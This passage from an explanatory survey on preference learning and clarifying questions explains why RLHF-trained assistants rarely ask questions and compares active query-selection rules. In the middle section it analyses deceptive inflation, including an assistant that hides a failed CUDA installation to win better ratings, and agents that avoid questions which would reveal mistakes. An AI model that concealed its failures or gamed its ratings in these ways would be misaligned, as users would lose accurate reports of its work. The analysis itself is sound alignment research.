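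The guess also gets a 7 however unsure the assistant is. The assistant would maximise its ratings by never asking, even though asking has the higher true value whenever the assistant is less than 90% sure which Georgia the user means.

Raters who knew what the user meant would help, but perhaps not enough. If they gave the right list a 7 and the wrong one a 2, the guess would average $0.6 \times 7 + 0.4 \times 2 = 5$, which is still higher than the question's 4. The assistant would gain by asking only if its best guess had less than a 40% chance of being right, but with two candidates the likelier one always has at least a 50% chance.

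In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect the same cause, though they call it speculation.

#### Evidence from training

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, tested more directly whether training on preferences reduces questions. They took 300 conversations in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a donation, and had a language model write its own version of each of that person's messages, given the conversation up to that point. In the emotional-support conversations, 27.9% of the human supporters' messages were follow-up questions and 3.1% were requests for clarification. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 10.8% and zero.

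To find out which stage of training was responsible, they trained an open model, Mistral 7B, first to imitate example conversations and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model using comparisons, without a separate reward model. At ten points in each stage, they measured how closely the timing of the model's questions and acknowledgements matched the human's, after correcting for chance. The first stage made no clear difference. During the second, agreement fell as training went on, with a correlation of −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.78 for clarifications.

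The evidence on frequency is weaker. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages to 16% after DPO, with overlapping margins of error, and clarifications stayed below 1%. But Shaikh and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained on human feedback. In those models, agreement fell by about 40% after preference training, and the frequency of questions and acknowledgements fell by 7% with PPO and 12% with DPO.

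The preference data contain a likely explanation. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used for the Mistral experiment, 13.8% of preferred replies included a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. These preferences are synthetic, so the difference shows what the training rewarded, not necessarily what human raters like.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions didn't fix their timing. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed it to use clarifying and follow-up questions, follow-ups rose to 42% of its messages, far above the human rate. Its clarifying questions matched the human ones slightly less well than chance would predict.

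A model that rarely asks questions can serve users worse, because their requests are often incomplete. Herlihy and colleagues had a language model classify 600 real requests to chatbots, and found that more than 23% left out something important. One user asked where to park near 72nd Street without naming a city. GPT-4 answered most such requests directly. The researchers also used simulated users to measure how well replies served the user's goal in recommendation tasks. Prompting the model to clarify when appropriate gave better results on incomplete requests and made little difference on complete ones.

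### Raters who judge appearances

A rater who waits until the job is finished may still see only part of what the agent did. Lang and colleagues analyse what RLHF learns in that case. In their model, each trajectory $s$ produces a sequence of observations $O(s)$, such as a log file, and the human sees only these observations. Different trajectories can produce the same log, so after reading a log $o$, the human gives each trajectory a probability $B(s \mid o)$ of being what really happened. The *belief matrix* $B$ contains these probabilities, with a row for every log and a column for every trajectory.

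If $G(s)$ is the true return of a trajectory, a log appears to the human to be worth

$$(B \cdot G)(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

The human chooses between logs by the Bradley-Terry formula, with these apparent returns in place of the real ones. The learner, however, assumes that the human saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns the *observed return*,

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = (B \cdot G)(O(s))$$

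up to an added constant. Training the policy then maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the expected value of $G_{\text{obs}}$. The human would have wanted it to maximise $J$, the expected value of $G$.

The human overestimates a trajectory by $E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ or underestimates it by $E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors, $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$, to define two ways in which a policy can be worse than a reference policy:

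- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher $\bar E^+$ than the reference policy and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It gets better ratings while making people overestimate it more.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower $\bar E^-$ than the reference policy and a lower $J$. It gives people a more accurate picture of its work, but at too high a price.

A doctoral student is overjustifying if they spend the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leave no time to discuss what to do next. This leaves the supervisor better informed but makes the meeting less useful.

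Their main theorem applies when observations are deterministic, meaning that the same trajectory always produces the same log. If RLHF would choose a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that is not truly optimal, and would not choose a truly optimal policy $\pi^*$, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

The definitions lead to this quickly. Since $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$ for every trajectory, the averages satisfy

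$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

Switching from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side goes up. The right side must also go up, so $\bar E^+$ rises or $\bar E^-$ falls. A rise in $\bar E^+$ together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a fall in $\bar E^-$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification. Lang and colleagues add that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model.

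#### Hiding a failed installation

In one of their examples, an assistant installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on such cards. Installing only the drivers has a return of 1. Trying to install CUDA as well changes the return to 11 if it succeeds and −4 if it fails with a visible error message. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure has a return of $-4 - r$, where $r$ is how much the user minds the concealment.

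If the log reports the drivers and doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after the drivers or hidden a failure. Suppose the user gives the hidden failure a probability of $h$. The log then appears to be worth

$$h(-4-r) + (1-h) \times 1 = 1 - h(5+r)$$

A visible failure appears to be worth −4, so hiding errors gets better ratings whenever $h < 5/(5+r)$. For $r = 1$, the threshold is 5/6, which means hiding errors gets better ratings unless the user is more than 83% sure of a cover-up.

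The values below are for $r = 1$, a 50% chance that CUDA installs successfully, and a user who considers the two explanations equally likely.

| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | True expected return, $J$ | Apparent expected return, $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

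The best policy is to try CUDA and show any errors, but RLHF produces a policy that hides them. This is deceptive inflation, because the user overestimates the assistant by 1.5 points on average. If $h$ is above 5/6, RLHF produces the best policy.

More suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing successfully, so the assistant ought to stop after the drivers. If the user is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, stopping appears to be worth −4.4. Trying CUDA openly both appears to be and is worth −2.5, so RLHF selects it. The assistant makes an attempt that will probably fail to show that it isn't hiding a failure, which is overjustification. A more trusting user would get the hidden failure instead. No level of suspicion makes RLHF select stopping, because an attempt with hidden errors produces the same silent log as stopping if it fails and a visible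 success if it doesn't.

#### Paying to prove success

In the other example, silence has the opposite meaning. The assistant has installed the programming language Python and can now install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log shows only errors, so a successful installation is silent. A "verbose" setting also shows successes, but the long log annoys the user and subtracts $r$ from the return. The return is otherwise 1 for Python alone, 6 for Python with NumPy, and 0 if the attempt to install NumPy fails.

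Let $t$ be the probability that the user gives to a silent log meaning success, and $p$ the chance that the installation works. Stopping after Python appears to be worth $1 + 5t$, and the verbose attempt appears to be worth $p(6-r)$. RLHF chooses to stop if

$$t > \frac{p(6-r) - 1}{5}$$

and otherwise chooses the verbose attempt. With $p = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, the threshold is 0.3.

The best policy is a quiet attempt, which has a true return of 3. RLHF doesn't choose it at any value of $t$, because to the user it looks the same as stopping when it succeeds and worse when it fails. A user with $t = 0.9$ gets an assistant that skips NumPy, and takes its silence for success. The true return is 1, but the apparent return is 5.5. This case shows both failures at once, since it also removes the small underestimate that the best policy would have caused. A user with $t = 0.1$ gets the verbose log,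 which has a true return of 2.5.

Lang and colleagues checked the thresholds by training on a simulated human's choices. The behaviour switched where they had predicted in the CUDA example, and the NumPy example had four exceptions near the boundary between policies. The problems are tiny and the simulated human follows the formula exactly, so the experiments confirm the calculation but provide no evidence about real users. When the learner had the correct belief matrix, it found the best policy in three of four test cases. In the fourth, even unlimited comparisons would have left part of the return undetermined.

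The gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ would close if the human knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from it. If an assistant always tried CUDA and hid the errors, such a user would know that silence meant failure, so $h$ would be 1 and hiding the errors would no longer raise the assistant's rating. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic and assume in their general model that the human doesn't know the agent's policy.

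The same incentives could affect an agent's questions. After a failed installation, an honest question such as "CUDA failed, should I try an older version?" would reveal the failure. In the first CUDA case, a silent log appears to be worth −2 and a visible failure −4, so asking would lose the agent 2 points if the user gave a rating at that point. With a suspicious user, the agent might instead ask permission for every harmless command because this makes it look careful.

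### When ratings cover the outcome

A rating-maximising agent will learn to ask questions if asking raises its ratings. Suppose the person going to Georgia rates the assistant after the trip, and the rating equals the true value of its help. Asking then gets a rating of 9 and guessing gets 6, so the agent learns to ask. This happens even if the reward model is fixed, because the answer helps the agent choose the packing list that will score better.

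Some evidence suggests that training can teach models to ask useful questions. Zhang and colleagues did this by labelling replies according to how simulated conversations turned out. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports that models completed more tasks in shorter dialogues after training with rewards designed to encourage useful clarifying questions. The argument against rating-maximising agents is therefore strongest when ratings cover single replies, and it weakens as ratings reflect more of what happens afterwards.

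But an agent trained in this way asks a question when asking will raise its rating, even when the answer won't help the user. For the email assistant, the pointless question about attaching the contract as a PDF was worth −1. Suppose raters like the considerate tone and give an extra 2 points for it. The question is now worth a net 1 point in ratings, so the agent will ask it every time, and it loses nothing by ignoring the answer. It might also prefer questions whose answers it can steer. And if an answer would expose a mistake that the rater would otherwise miss, the agent still has a reason not to ask.

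### How often assistants ask

Later measurements mostly confirm that language models ask few questions, though some comparisons are less clear than they look. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of people using ChatGPT models and Bing Chat. Users clarified something in 6% of their turns and the assistants in 2%. But in a third dataset, a human playing the assistant also asked for or gave clarification in only 2% of turns. The tasks differed, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the human assistant's low rate is a reason not to read too much into the threefold gap between users and models.

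In the logs with AI assistants, users corrected or restated their requests in about 23% of turns, compared with 7% when a human played the assistant. The AI assistants also gave far more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, while human assistants did so in 5%. A long answer that covers several possibilities can replace a question, but the user then has to find the relevant part.

The same researchers built a test from 1,740 real requests, some of which called for a question. Models were right 96% of the time when no question was necessary and about 2% of the time when one was. Their average score was 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The labels for which requests need a question are based on predictions of what the user would do next, and some are debatable. For instance, a model fails on "What causes tailbone pain?" if it only lists the usual causes. The result is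 more convincing for requests like "I need to remove a heart", where it isn't clear whether the user means surgery or a picture.

Models rarely ask clarifying questions, even though they can often recognise that a request is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, the models nearly always answered. The highest rate of clarifying questions was about 5%, and it fell further when the models also received relevant passages from Wikipedia.

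Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect ambiguity but have learned from their rewards not to show it. However, many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success at detecting ambiguity came from a readiness to say "ambiguous". The reward explanation fits the experiments on preference training, but Su and Cardie didn't vary the rewards, so they can't separate it from other explanations. They also tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. Later in the year, *Let Me Clarify* (2026) and *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) still describe clarifying questions as rare, but they rely on earlier studies and don't measure how often the newest models ask them.

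Other results suggest that models ask the wrong questions, or ask at the wrong time, more than that they ask too few overall. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that most models ask too little as a conversation gets longer, yet ask too much when the user has refused to answer. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared models with people building together in Minecraft. People hardly ever asked which object their partner meant, but often asked when they were unsure about the task. The models asked more than people did about objects and less about the task. A model could therefore ask as often as people do and still ask about the wrong things.

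The clearest exception comes from software agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, which fits the view that agents rarely ask questions because of what their training rewards.

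Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to ask for approval in 11%. Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may have affected the numbers. Anthropic didn't report how often the user's answer changed what the agent did next.

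## How an agent chooses an informative question

A robot learning how someone wants their coffee carried could ask about thousands of pairs of trajectories, and most of the answers would teach it very little. Active preference learning methods therefore score each possible query and ask the highest-scoring one. There are several ways to calculate the score, and they can lead to very different questions.

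### Asking one question at a time

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), learn the weights $w$ of a reward function in a loop of four steps:

1. Hold a belief $b(w)$ over the possible weights. In practice, the robot keeps a sample of plausible weights, for example 100 of them.
2. Score a large number of candidate queries. Bıyık and colleagues used 500,000 pairs of trajectories, which they generated with random actions.
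3. Show the person the pair with the highest score.
4. Update the belief by Bayes' rule, using the human model's probability $P(a \mid Q, w)$ that someone with weights $w$ gives answer $a$ to query $Q$.

The loop then starts again with the new belief. The robot doesn't plan several questions ahead because finding the best sequence is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently for large problems.

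### A choice of three questions

Suppose the coffee robot can take three routes. As before, every step subtracts 0.2 points, and the straight line takes 5 steps, 3 of them over the laptop. A short detour takes 10 steps, 4 of them next to the person's elbow. A long detour takes 20 steps and avoids both. The robot doesn't know how much the person minds coffee over the laptop, or whether they mind it near their elbow, and it considers three reward functions possible.

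| Candidate reward | Belief | Straight line | Short detour | Long detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: −1 per step over the laptop | 0.5 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| B: −5 per step over the laptop | 0.4 | −16 | −2 | −4 |
| C: −5 per step over the laptop, −2 per step near the elbow | 0.1 | −16 | −10 | −4 |

If the robot had to choose now, it would take the short detour, which has an expected return of −2.8. That is the best route under A and B, but a bad mistake under C. Before it sets off, the robot can ask one of three questions:

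- The laptop question compares the straight line with a 40-step tour of the table that avoids both the laptop and the elbow and has a return of −8. Someone with reward A would prefer the straight line, and someone with B or C would prefer the tour.
- The elbow question compares the short detour with the long one.
- The twin question compares two copies of the short detour, with the mug a millimetre higher in one of them.

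The calculations below use the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta = 1$.

### Volume removal and information gain

Let $\bar P(a)$ be the probability that the robot gives to answer $a$ before it asks, averaged over its belief. *Volume removal*, which Sadigh and colleagues used for robots in 2017, treats the belief as a volume and measures how much of it an answer cuts away. Answer $a$ reduces the weight of each candidate from $b(w)$ to $b(w)\,P(a \mid Q, w)$, which leaves a total of $\bar P(a)$. The expected amount removed is

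$$V(Q) = \sum_a \bar P(a)\,\bigl(1 - \bar P(a)\bigr) = 1 - \sum_a \bar P(a)^2$$

With two possible answers, the highest score is 0.5, and a question gets it whenever the robot considers both answers equally likely. But the robot may be unable to predict an answer because the person can't tell the options apart. The twin question scores 0.5, slightly more than the laptop question, although its answer reveals nothing.

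Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question showing the same trajectory twice always gets the top score under this rule. They say the rule still works well in practice because the search for the best question usually gets stuck on a different one. Even then, the question may be hard to answer. For example, a robot that considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the person's favourite would ask whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1, because that splits the range in half.

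*Information gain* corrects this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty:

$$I(Q) = H(\bar P) - \sum_w b(w)\, H\bigl(P(\cdot \mid Q, w)\bigr)$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how unsure the person would be when answering, averaged over the candidate rewards. For the twin question both terms are 1, so the score is 0. The elbow question scores 0.74 − 0.48 = 0.26 bits. The laptop question scores 0.93 bits because the robot cannot predict the person's answer, but the person would have little doubt about it.

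Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal by having 15 participants answer questions about a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and 12 answer questions about a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from those questions. Simulated users gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers with information gain, depending on the task, and 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal.

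### Disagreement and the value of an answer

Calculating information gain requires samples from the belief, which are hard to get when the reward model is a neural network with thousands of weights or more. A common substitute is to train several networks separately and ask where they disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did. If model $m$ gives probability $P_m$ to the first option, the disagreement among $M$ models is the variance

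$$D(Q) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (P_m - \bar P)^2$$

Suppose the coffee robot has ten models, five like A, four like B and one like C. The laptop question then scores 0.24, the elbow question 0.07 and the twin question 0. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) defines disagreement by which option each model predicts the person will choose, not by the probabilities. That version can bring back the problem with volume removal. If half of the models rate the higher mug very slightly better and half very slightly worse, their predictions split evenly and the twin question gets the maximum score of 0.25.

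None of these three rules considers what the robot will do with the answer. The *expected value of information* does:

$$\text{EVOI}(Q) = \sum_a \bar P(a)\,\max_{\xi}\, \mathbb{E}[G(\xi) \mid a] \;-\; \max_{\xi}\, \mathbb{E}[G(\xi)]$$

Here $\xi$ is a route and $G(\xi)$ is its return. The first term is the robot's expected return if it picks its route after hearing the answer, and the second is its expected return if it picks now.

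For the elbow question, the robot assigns a probability of 0.21 to the answer "the long detour". That answer would raise its belief in C from 0.1 to 0.48 and lower the expected return of the short detour to about −5.9, so the robot would switch to the long one. Averaged over both answers, the question is worth 0.38 points.

The laptop question is worth nothing because neither answer would change how the robot carries the coffee, though either would teach it a lot about the person. If the person prefers the straight line, the reward is almost certainly A and the short detour is best. If they prefer the tour, the belief in C rises to only 0.20, and the short detour, at −3.6, is still better than the long one, at −4.

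| Question | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Disagreement | Expected value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.4998 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Elbow | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Twin | 0.5000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of information is also in the same units as the return, which makes it easier to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question from its information gain and stop when every question scores below zero, so the designer has to set the penalty in bits. With expected value, the designer only has to decide how many points an interruption subtracts from the return. If it subtracts half a point, the coffee robot shouldn't ask anything.

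However, the values in the last column depend on this table and these routes. Without the two detours, the robot would have to choose between the straight line and the tour, and the answer to the laptop question would be worth about 2 points. A robot that learns a reward function for many future jobs can't calculate the value of a question without some idea of what those jobs will be. Information gain avoids this difficulty by treating every difference between reward functions as worth learning.

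### Learning only the differences that matter

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, offer a rule between these two extremes. The designer supplies a function $f(w, w')$ that says how similar two reward functions are for the purpose at hand. The robot then asks the question after which the candidates it still considers plausible will be most alike:

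$$S_f(Q) = \sum_a \frac{\sum_{w,w'} b(w)\,b(w')\,P(a \mid Q,w)\,P(a \mid Q,w')\,f(w,w')}{\bar P(a)}$$

This is the average similarity between two candidates drawn at random from the robot's belief after the answer. Bayes' rule lets the robot calculate it from its current belief, so it doesn't need a new set of samples for every possible answer to every query.

For the coffee robot, suppose $f$ is 1 if two reward functions favour the same route and 0 if they don't, so A and B count as the same. Before any question, two randomly drawn candidates agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. The twin question leaves this at 0.82, the laptop question raises it to 0.84 and the elbow question raises it to 0.90, so the robot asks about the elbow. If $f$ is instead the logarithm of the updated belief, the rule becomes ordinary information gain.

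An earlier rule by Wilde and colleagues, which Ellis and colleagues discuss, also focuses on behaviour. The robot picks the two plausible reward functions that would do the most harm if one were mistaken for the other, and shows the person the best trajectory for each. In the example, this again produces the elbow question. But the robot must compute the best trajectory for every reward function it considers, which is often too slow. Ellis and colleagues' method only requires comparing reward functions, for instance by whether they predict the same answers or rank a set of trajectories the same way.

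The rule was tested on three problems where the learner is trained in one setting and has to perform in another. In the first, a simulated robot arm learned where a patient wanted a spoon, and the learned reward then had to work for a different model of arm. In the second, the learner compared comments from an online forum about pets and then had to judge comments from a forum about philosophy. The third used artificial trajectories with 15 features, 10 of which had a different distribution in the new setting. The new rule beat information gain in all three, by up to 85%. All the answers came from simulated people who followed the Boltzmann model and picked the better option about 95% of the time.

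The advantage comes from telling the learner what the new setting looks like. Designers who don't know where their system will be used can't provide that information, and a poor guess could lead the robot to skip the question that turns out to matter.

There is also some doubt about how much the robot loses by choosing one question at a time. Bıyık and colleagues gave a proof that the loss is small for information gain. Ellis and colleagues, including Bıyık, cite later work for the claim that no such guarantee is known. They give a guarantee for their own rule only when $f$ satisfies certain conditions, chiefly that questions bring diminishing returns.

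### Choosing whom to ask

The robot can use the same scores to choose whom to ask. It treats the elbow question as a separate query for each person, with that person's $\beta$. Suppose three colleagues want the same thing but answer with different amounts of care. Asking a careful colleague with $\beta = 3$ is worth 0.60 points, and asking an average one with $\beta = 1$ is worth 0.38. If the careful colleague is busy and interrupting them subtracts an extra 0.3 points, the robot should ask the average one.

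A single answer from a careless colleague with $\beta = 0.3$ is worth nothing, because it would not change the route. If the colleague's mistakes are independent, two answers would be worth 0.22 points, because the robot would switch to the long detour if both favoured it. A robot that looks only one question ahead would miss the value of asking twice.

A less reliable person can give a more informative answer. Suppose the robot has narrowed the candidates down to A and B, which are equally likely, and asks someone to compare the straight line with the short detour. Both reward functions favour the detour, by 2 points under A and by 14 under B. A careful person will almost always choose the detour under either one, so their answer gives only 0.001 bits of information. The average colleague's answer gives 0.06 bits and the careless one's 0.17, because people who sometimes make mistakes make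 fewer when the difference is large. This works only if the person's mistakes follow the formula. Someone who answers at random on some days would mislead the robot.

The robot also has to learn each person's reliability, $\beta$. One person's answers aren't enough, because doubling $\beta$ and halving every return leaves all the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. A person who always picks the detour may be answering carefully or may just care a lot about laptops. If two people share the same preferences, the robot can at least compare their reliability. If one picks the detour 88% of the time and the other 73%, the log-odds are about 2 and 1, so the first person's $\beta$ is about twice the second's.

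Bıyık and colleagues studied robots learning from people who could also answer "about equal" and who differed in how small a difference they could perceive. In simulations, the robot learned faster when it knew each person's threshold. But offering the "about equal" option helped even when the robot had to learn the threshold along with the reward. For language models, Zhao and Jun (*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, 2026) mention a 2024 method by Liu and colleagues that accounts for differences in labellers' expertise when selecting comparisons.

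This approach assumes that people want the same thing and differ only in how well they express it. If one colleague wants the coffee delivered quickly and another wants it kept away from the laptop, a model with a single reward function will treat their disagreement as mistakes in their answers.

### Gains over random questions

A selection rule is useful only if it works better than choosing questions at random, which takes no computation. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing questions by disagreement sometimes did worse than random selection, and later results are also mixed.

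#### Simulated robots

Bıyık and colleagues mostly compared information gain with volume removal, which is a weaker test. They say simulated users answered wrongly only slightly less often when questions were chosen by information gain than when they were chosen at random.

Zhou and Biyik's method, Preference EKF, maintains a probability distribution over a neural network's weights. It allows the weights to vary in only 200 directions and estimates them with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. After each answer, the filter updates its estimate and its uncertainty, and the robot can then sample as many reward models as it needs to calculate information gain. The method was about five times faster than training an ensemble of five networks.

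Zhou and Biyik compared three methods of learning a reward model (an ensemble, dropout and Preference EKF) on 12 control tasks, including walking robots and a robotic hand that twirls a pen. Each learner started with 8 comparisons and chose 60 more, and 5 to 15% of the simulated answers were wrong. The score measured how well the reward models predicted new answers over the course of learning. Choosing questions by information gain instead of at random raised the ensemble's score by 0.12. It raised Preference EKF's score by only 0.01, which was not statistically significant, and lowered dropout's by 0.02. Preference EKF with random questions still scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with selected ones. In these tests, a better method of learning from the answers improved predictions more than a better choice of questions did.

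Two further results weaken the case for selection. When Zhou and Biyik used answers that other researchers had crowdsourced from real people, selection didn't help any of the methods. They suspect this was because the people had different preferences. Also, some reward models predicted answers much better than others, but the policies trained on them performed about equally well.

#### Comparing language-model responses

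Zhao and Jun study a learner that has a fixed set of response pairs and wants to predict correctly which response people prefer in every pair. Many existing methods ask about the pair whose difference in reward they know least precisely. Zhao and Jun point out that a learner may know a difference only roughly and still be sure which response is better. Their simpler rule picks the pair with the highest value of

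$$(\text{margin of error}) - |\text{estimated difference in reward}|$$

so it asks about pairs where the sign of the difference is in doubt. They illustrate the advantage with $d$ unrelated pairs, where the difference is 1 in all but one pair and a small number $\epsilon$ in the last. Asking about the least precise estimate takes a number of answers that grows as $d/\epsilon^2$, compared with $d + 1/\epsilon^2$ for the new rule. For 20 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$ that is 2,000 against 120, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

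For a more elaborate algorithm, they prove a guarantee that depends on the particular problem. The main term in the number of answers is

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_{z}\, \frac{\lVert z \rVert^2_{H(\lambda)^{-1}}}{(z^\top \theta^*)^2}$$

where $z$ describes a pair by its features, $z^\top\theta^*$ is the true difference in reward, and $\lambda$ says how the learner divides its questions among the pairs. The numerator measures how uncertain the learner remains about the pair under that division. A problem is therefore hard if some pair has a small difference that other pairs say little about. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. Zhao and Jun also prove that no reliable method can do much better on this main term, as long as the differences in reward aren't too large.

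The guarantee requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features. The algorithm also has to collect a second answer to every question it asks, because the proof needs data in which earlier answers don't influence later questions.

Zhao and Jun used Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences and trained only the last layer of a reward model. Over 50 runs, their simpler rule predicted preferences more accurately than random selection and four other methods. It also led to better choices when the reward model picked the best of eight responses, though some of those differences were within the margin of error. In an artificial problem, the popular rule of asking about the pairs the model rates most nearly equal did worst, because those pairs were all alike and the learner neglected the rest.

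A small $\epsilon$ also means that people barely prefer one response to the other. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, a person would pick the better response only 52.5% of the time, yet the learner uses most of its questions on that pair. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should capture fine distinctions and not just pick a winner, but these questions are among the least valuable for an agent meant to avoid serious mistakes.

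#### Training the language model itself

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models respond to each prompt, used different rules to pick two of the responses, and asked another language model which was better. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the results, and separately trained a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on standard benchmarks.

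| Selection rule | Model trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax: most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS: large predicted gap in quality | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: largest gap that is plausible | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen: always the same strong and weak model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues regard differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise. For DPO, picking pairs with a large gap clearly beat random selection, and 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. Picking the most uncertain comparison did worse than random. For reward models, DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random selection by a smaller margin, and DeltaQwen did much worse than random. Random selection also did well with two alternatives to DPO, given enough data.

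In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues reached a much less favourable result. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the model being trained generates both responses in each pair. Their active method first selected the prompts where the model's output was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in the model's own implied reward. This gave no consistent advantage over random pairs and made each training cycle take 20 times as long. On prompts that test for harmless behaviour, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection had the higher win rate for all three models tested. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, the model trained on random pairs won 85% of comparisons with the starting model, while the one trained on actively selected pairs won 66%.

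Active selection seemed to prevent some severe failures. With two weaker judges, Gemma 2B lost an average of 10 to 12 percentage points on general benchmarks under random selection and almost nothing under active selection. Each average comes from only three runs, and the results vary enormously between runs, so one or two failed runs may account for the average losses. In one run, the model's responses shrank until they were all empty, while its win rate according to the judge rose above 70%. Choosing different questions will not help much if the judge prefers empty responses.

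### Why the results differ

The two language-model experiments more likely differ because of the responses they had to choose from than because one looked for large gaps and the other for uncertainty. Oh and colleagues also selected pairs with a large predicted gap, so the selection rule can't explain the difference on its own. Thirty models of different sizes produce some very good and some very poor responses to the same prompt. Oh and colleagues used a single model, whose attempts are more alike, so even the largest gap may be small. They also estimated the gap with the model in training, not a separate reward model. They suggest that the model's own responses already provide useful comparisons, which leaves little for selection to improve.

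A good training example can also be a poor question. DPO learns from the contrast between two responses, so pairing a clearly good response with a clearly bad one gives the model a strong signal, but the agent can usually predict which one the judge will prefer. DeltaQwen got the best DPO score without asking a judge, by assuming that the larger model's response was better. For the coffee robot, a clip of a safe detour paired with a clip of the mug tipping onto the keyboard might be excellent training material, but all three candidate rewards predict the same answer, so asking wouldn't help tell them apart. The large DPO gains in *ActiveUltraFeedback* are therefore weak evidence that selected questions help an agent discover what people want. The reward model's smaller gains over random selection are more relevant.

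How much question selection helps also depends on the learner. In Zhou and Biyik's tests, an ensemble of five networks gained a lot from better questions, while a learner that already made good use of random questions gained almost nothing. Ellis and colleagues found large differences between selection rules when the learner had to apply its reward in a new setting. Typical questions from the old setting may miss what matters in the new one.

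Most of these experiments measure average performance, which is a poor measure of rare but serious errors. Suppose only one in a thousand possible comparisons would reveal that the person minds hot coffee near their elbow. Sixty random questions would include such a comparison about 6% of the time, and a reward model that never learned this preference would still predict almost all the other answers correctly. A robot that gives candidate C some probability can look for that comparison and ask about it directly. Choosing questions may help most with such rare errors, but an average over ordinary comparisons would hardly show the benefit.

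## Correcting a faulty reward with questions about chosen behaviour

Training a policy on a faulty reward model also helps people find the model's faults. If the model scores a behaviour too highly, training pushes the policy towards that behaviour, and a person who watches a clip of it can object. Refitting the model with the objection as new data lowers the score, and further training moves the policy away from the behaviour. Nobody has to guess in advance which behaviours the model overrates, because training keeps leading the policy to them.

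### How an answer repairs the reward

Suppose the coffee robot learned its reward model from clips recorded at a table where nobody was sitting. The person's true reward subtracts 0.2 points per step, another 5 for each step over the laptop and another 2 for each step near their elbow. The robot learned about the laptop from the clips. Its model also has a weight for the elbow, but that weight is still zero because the clips didn't show anyone at the table.

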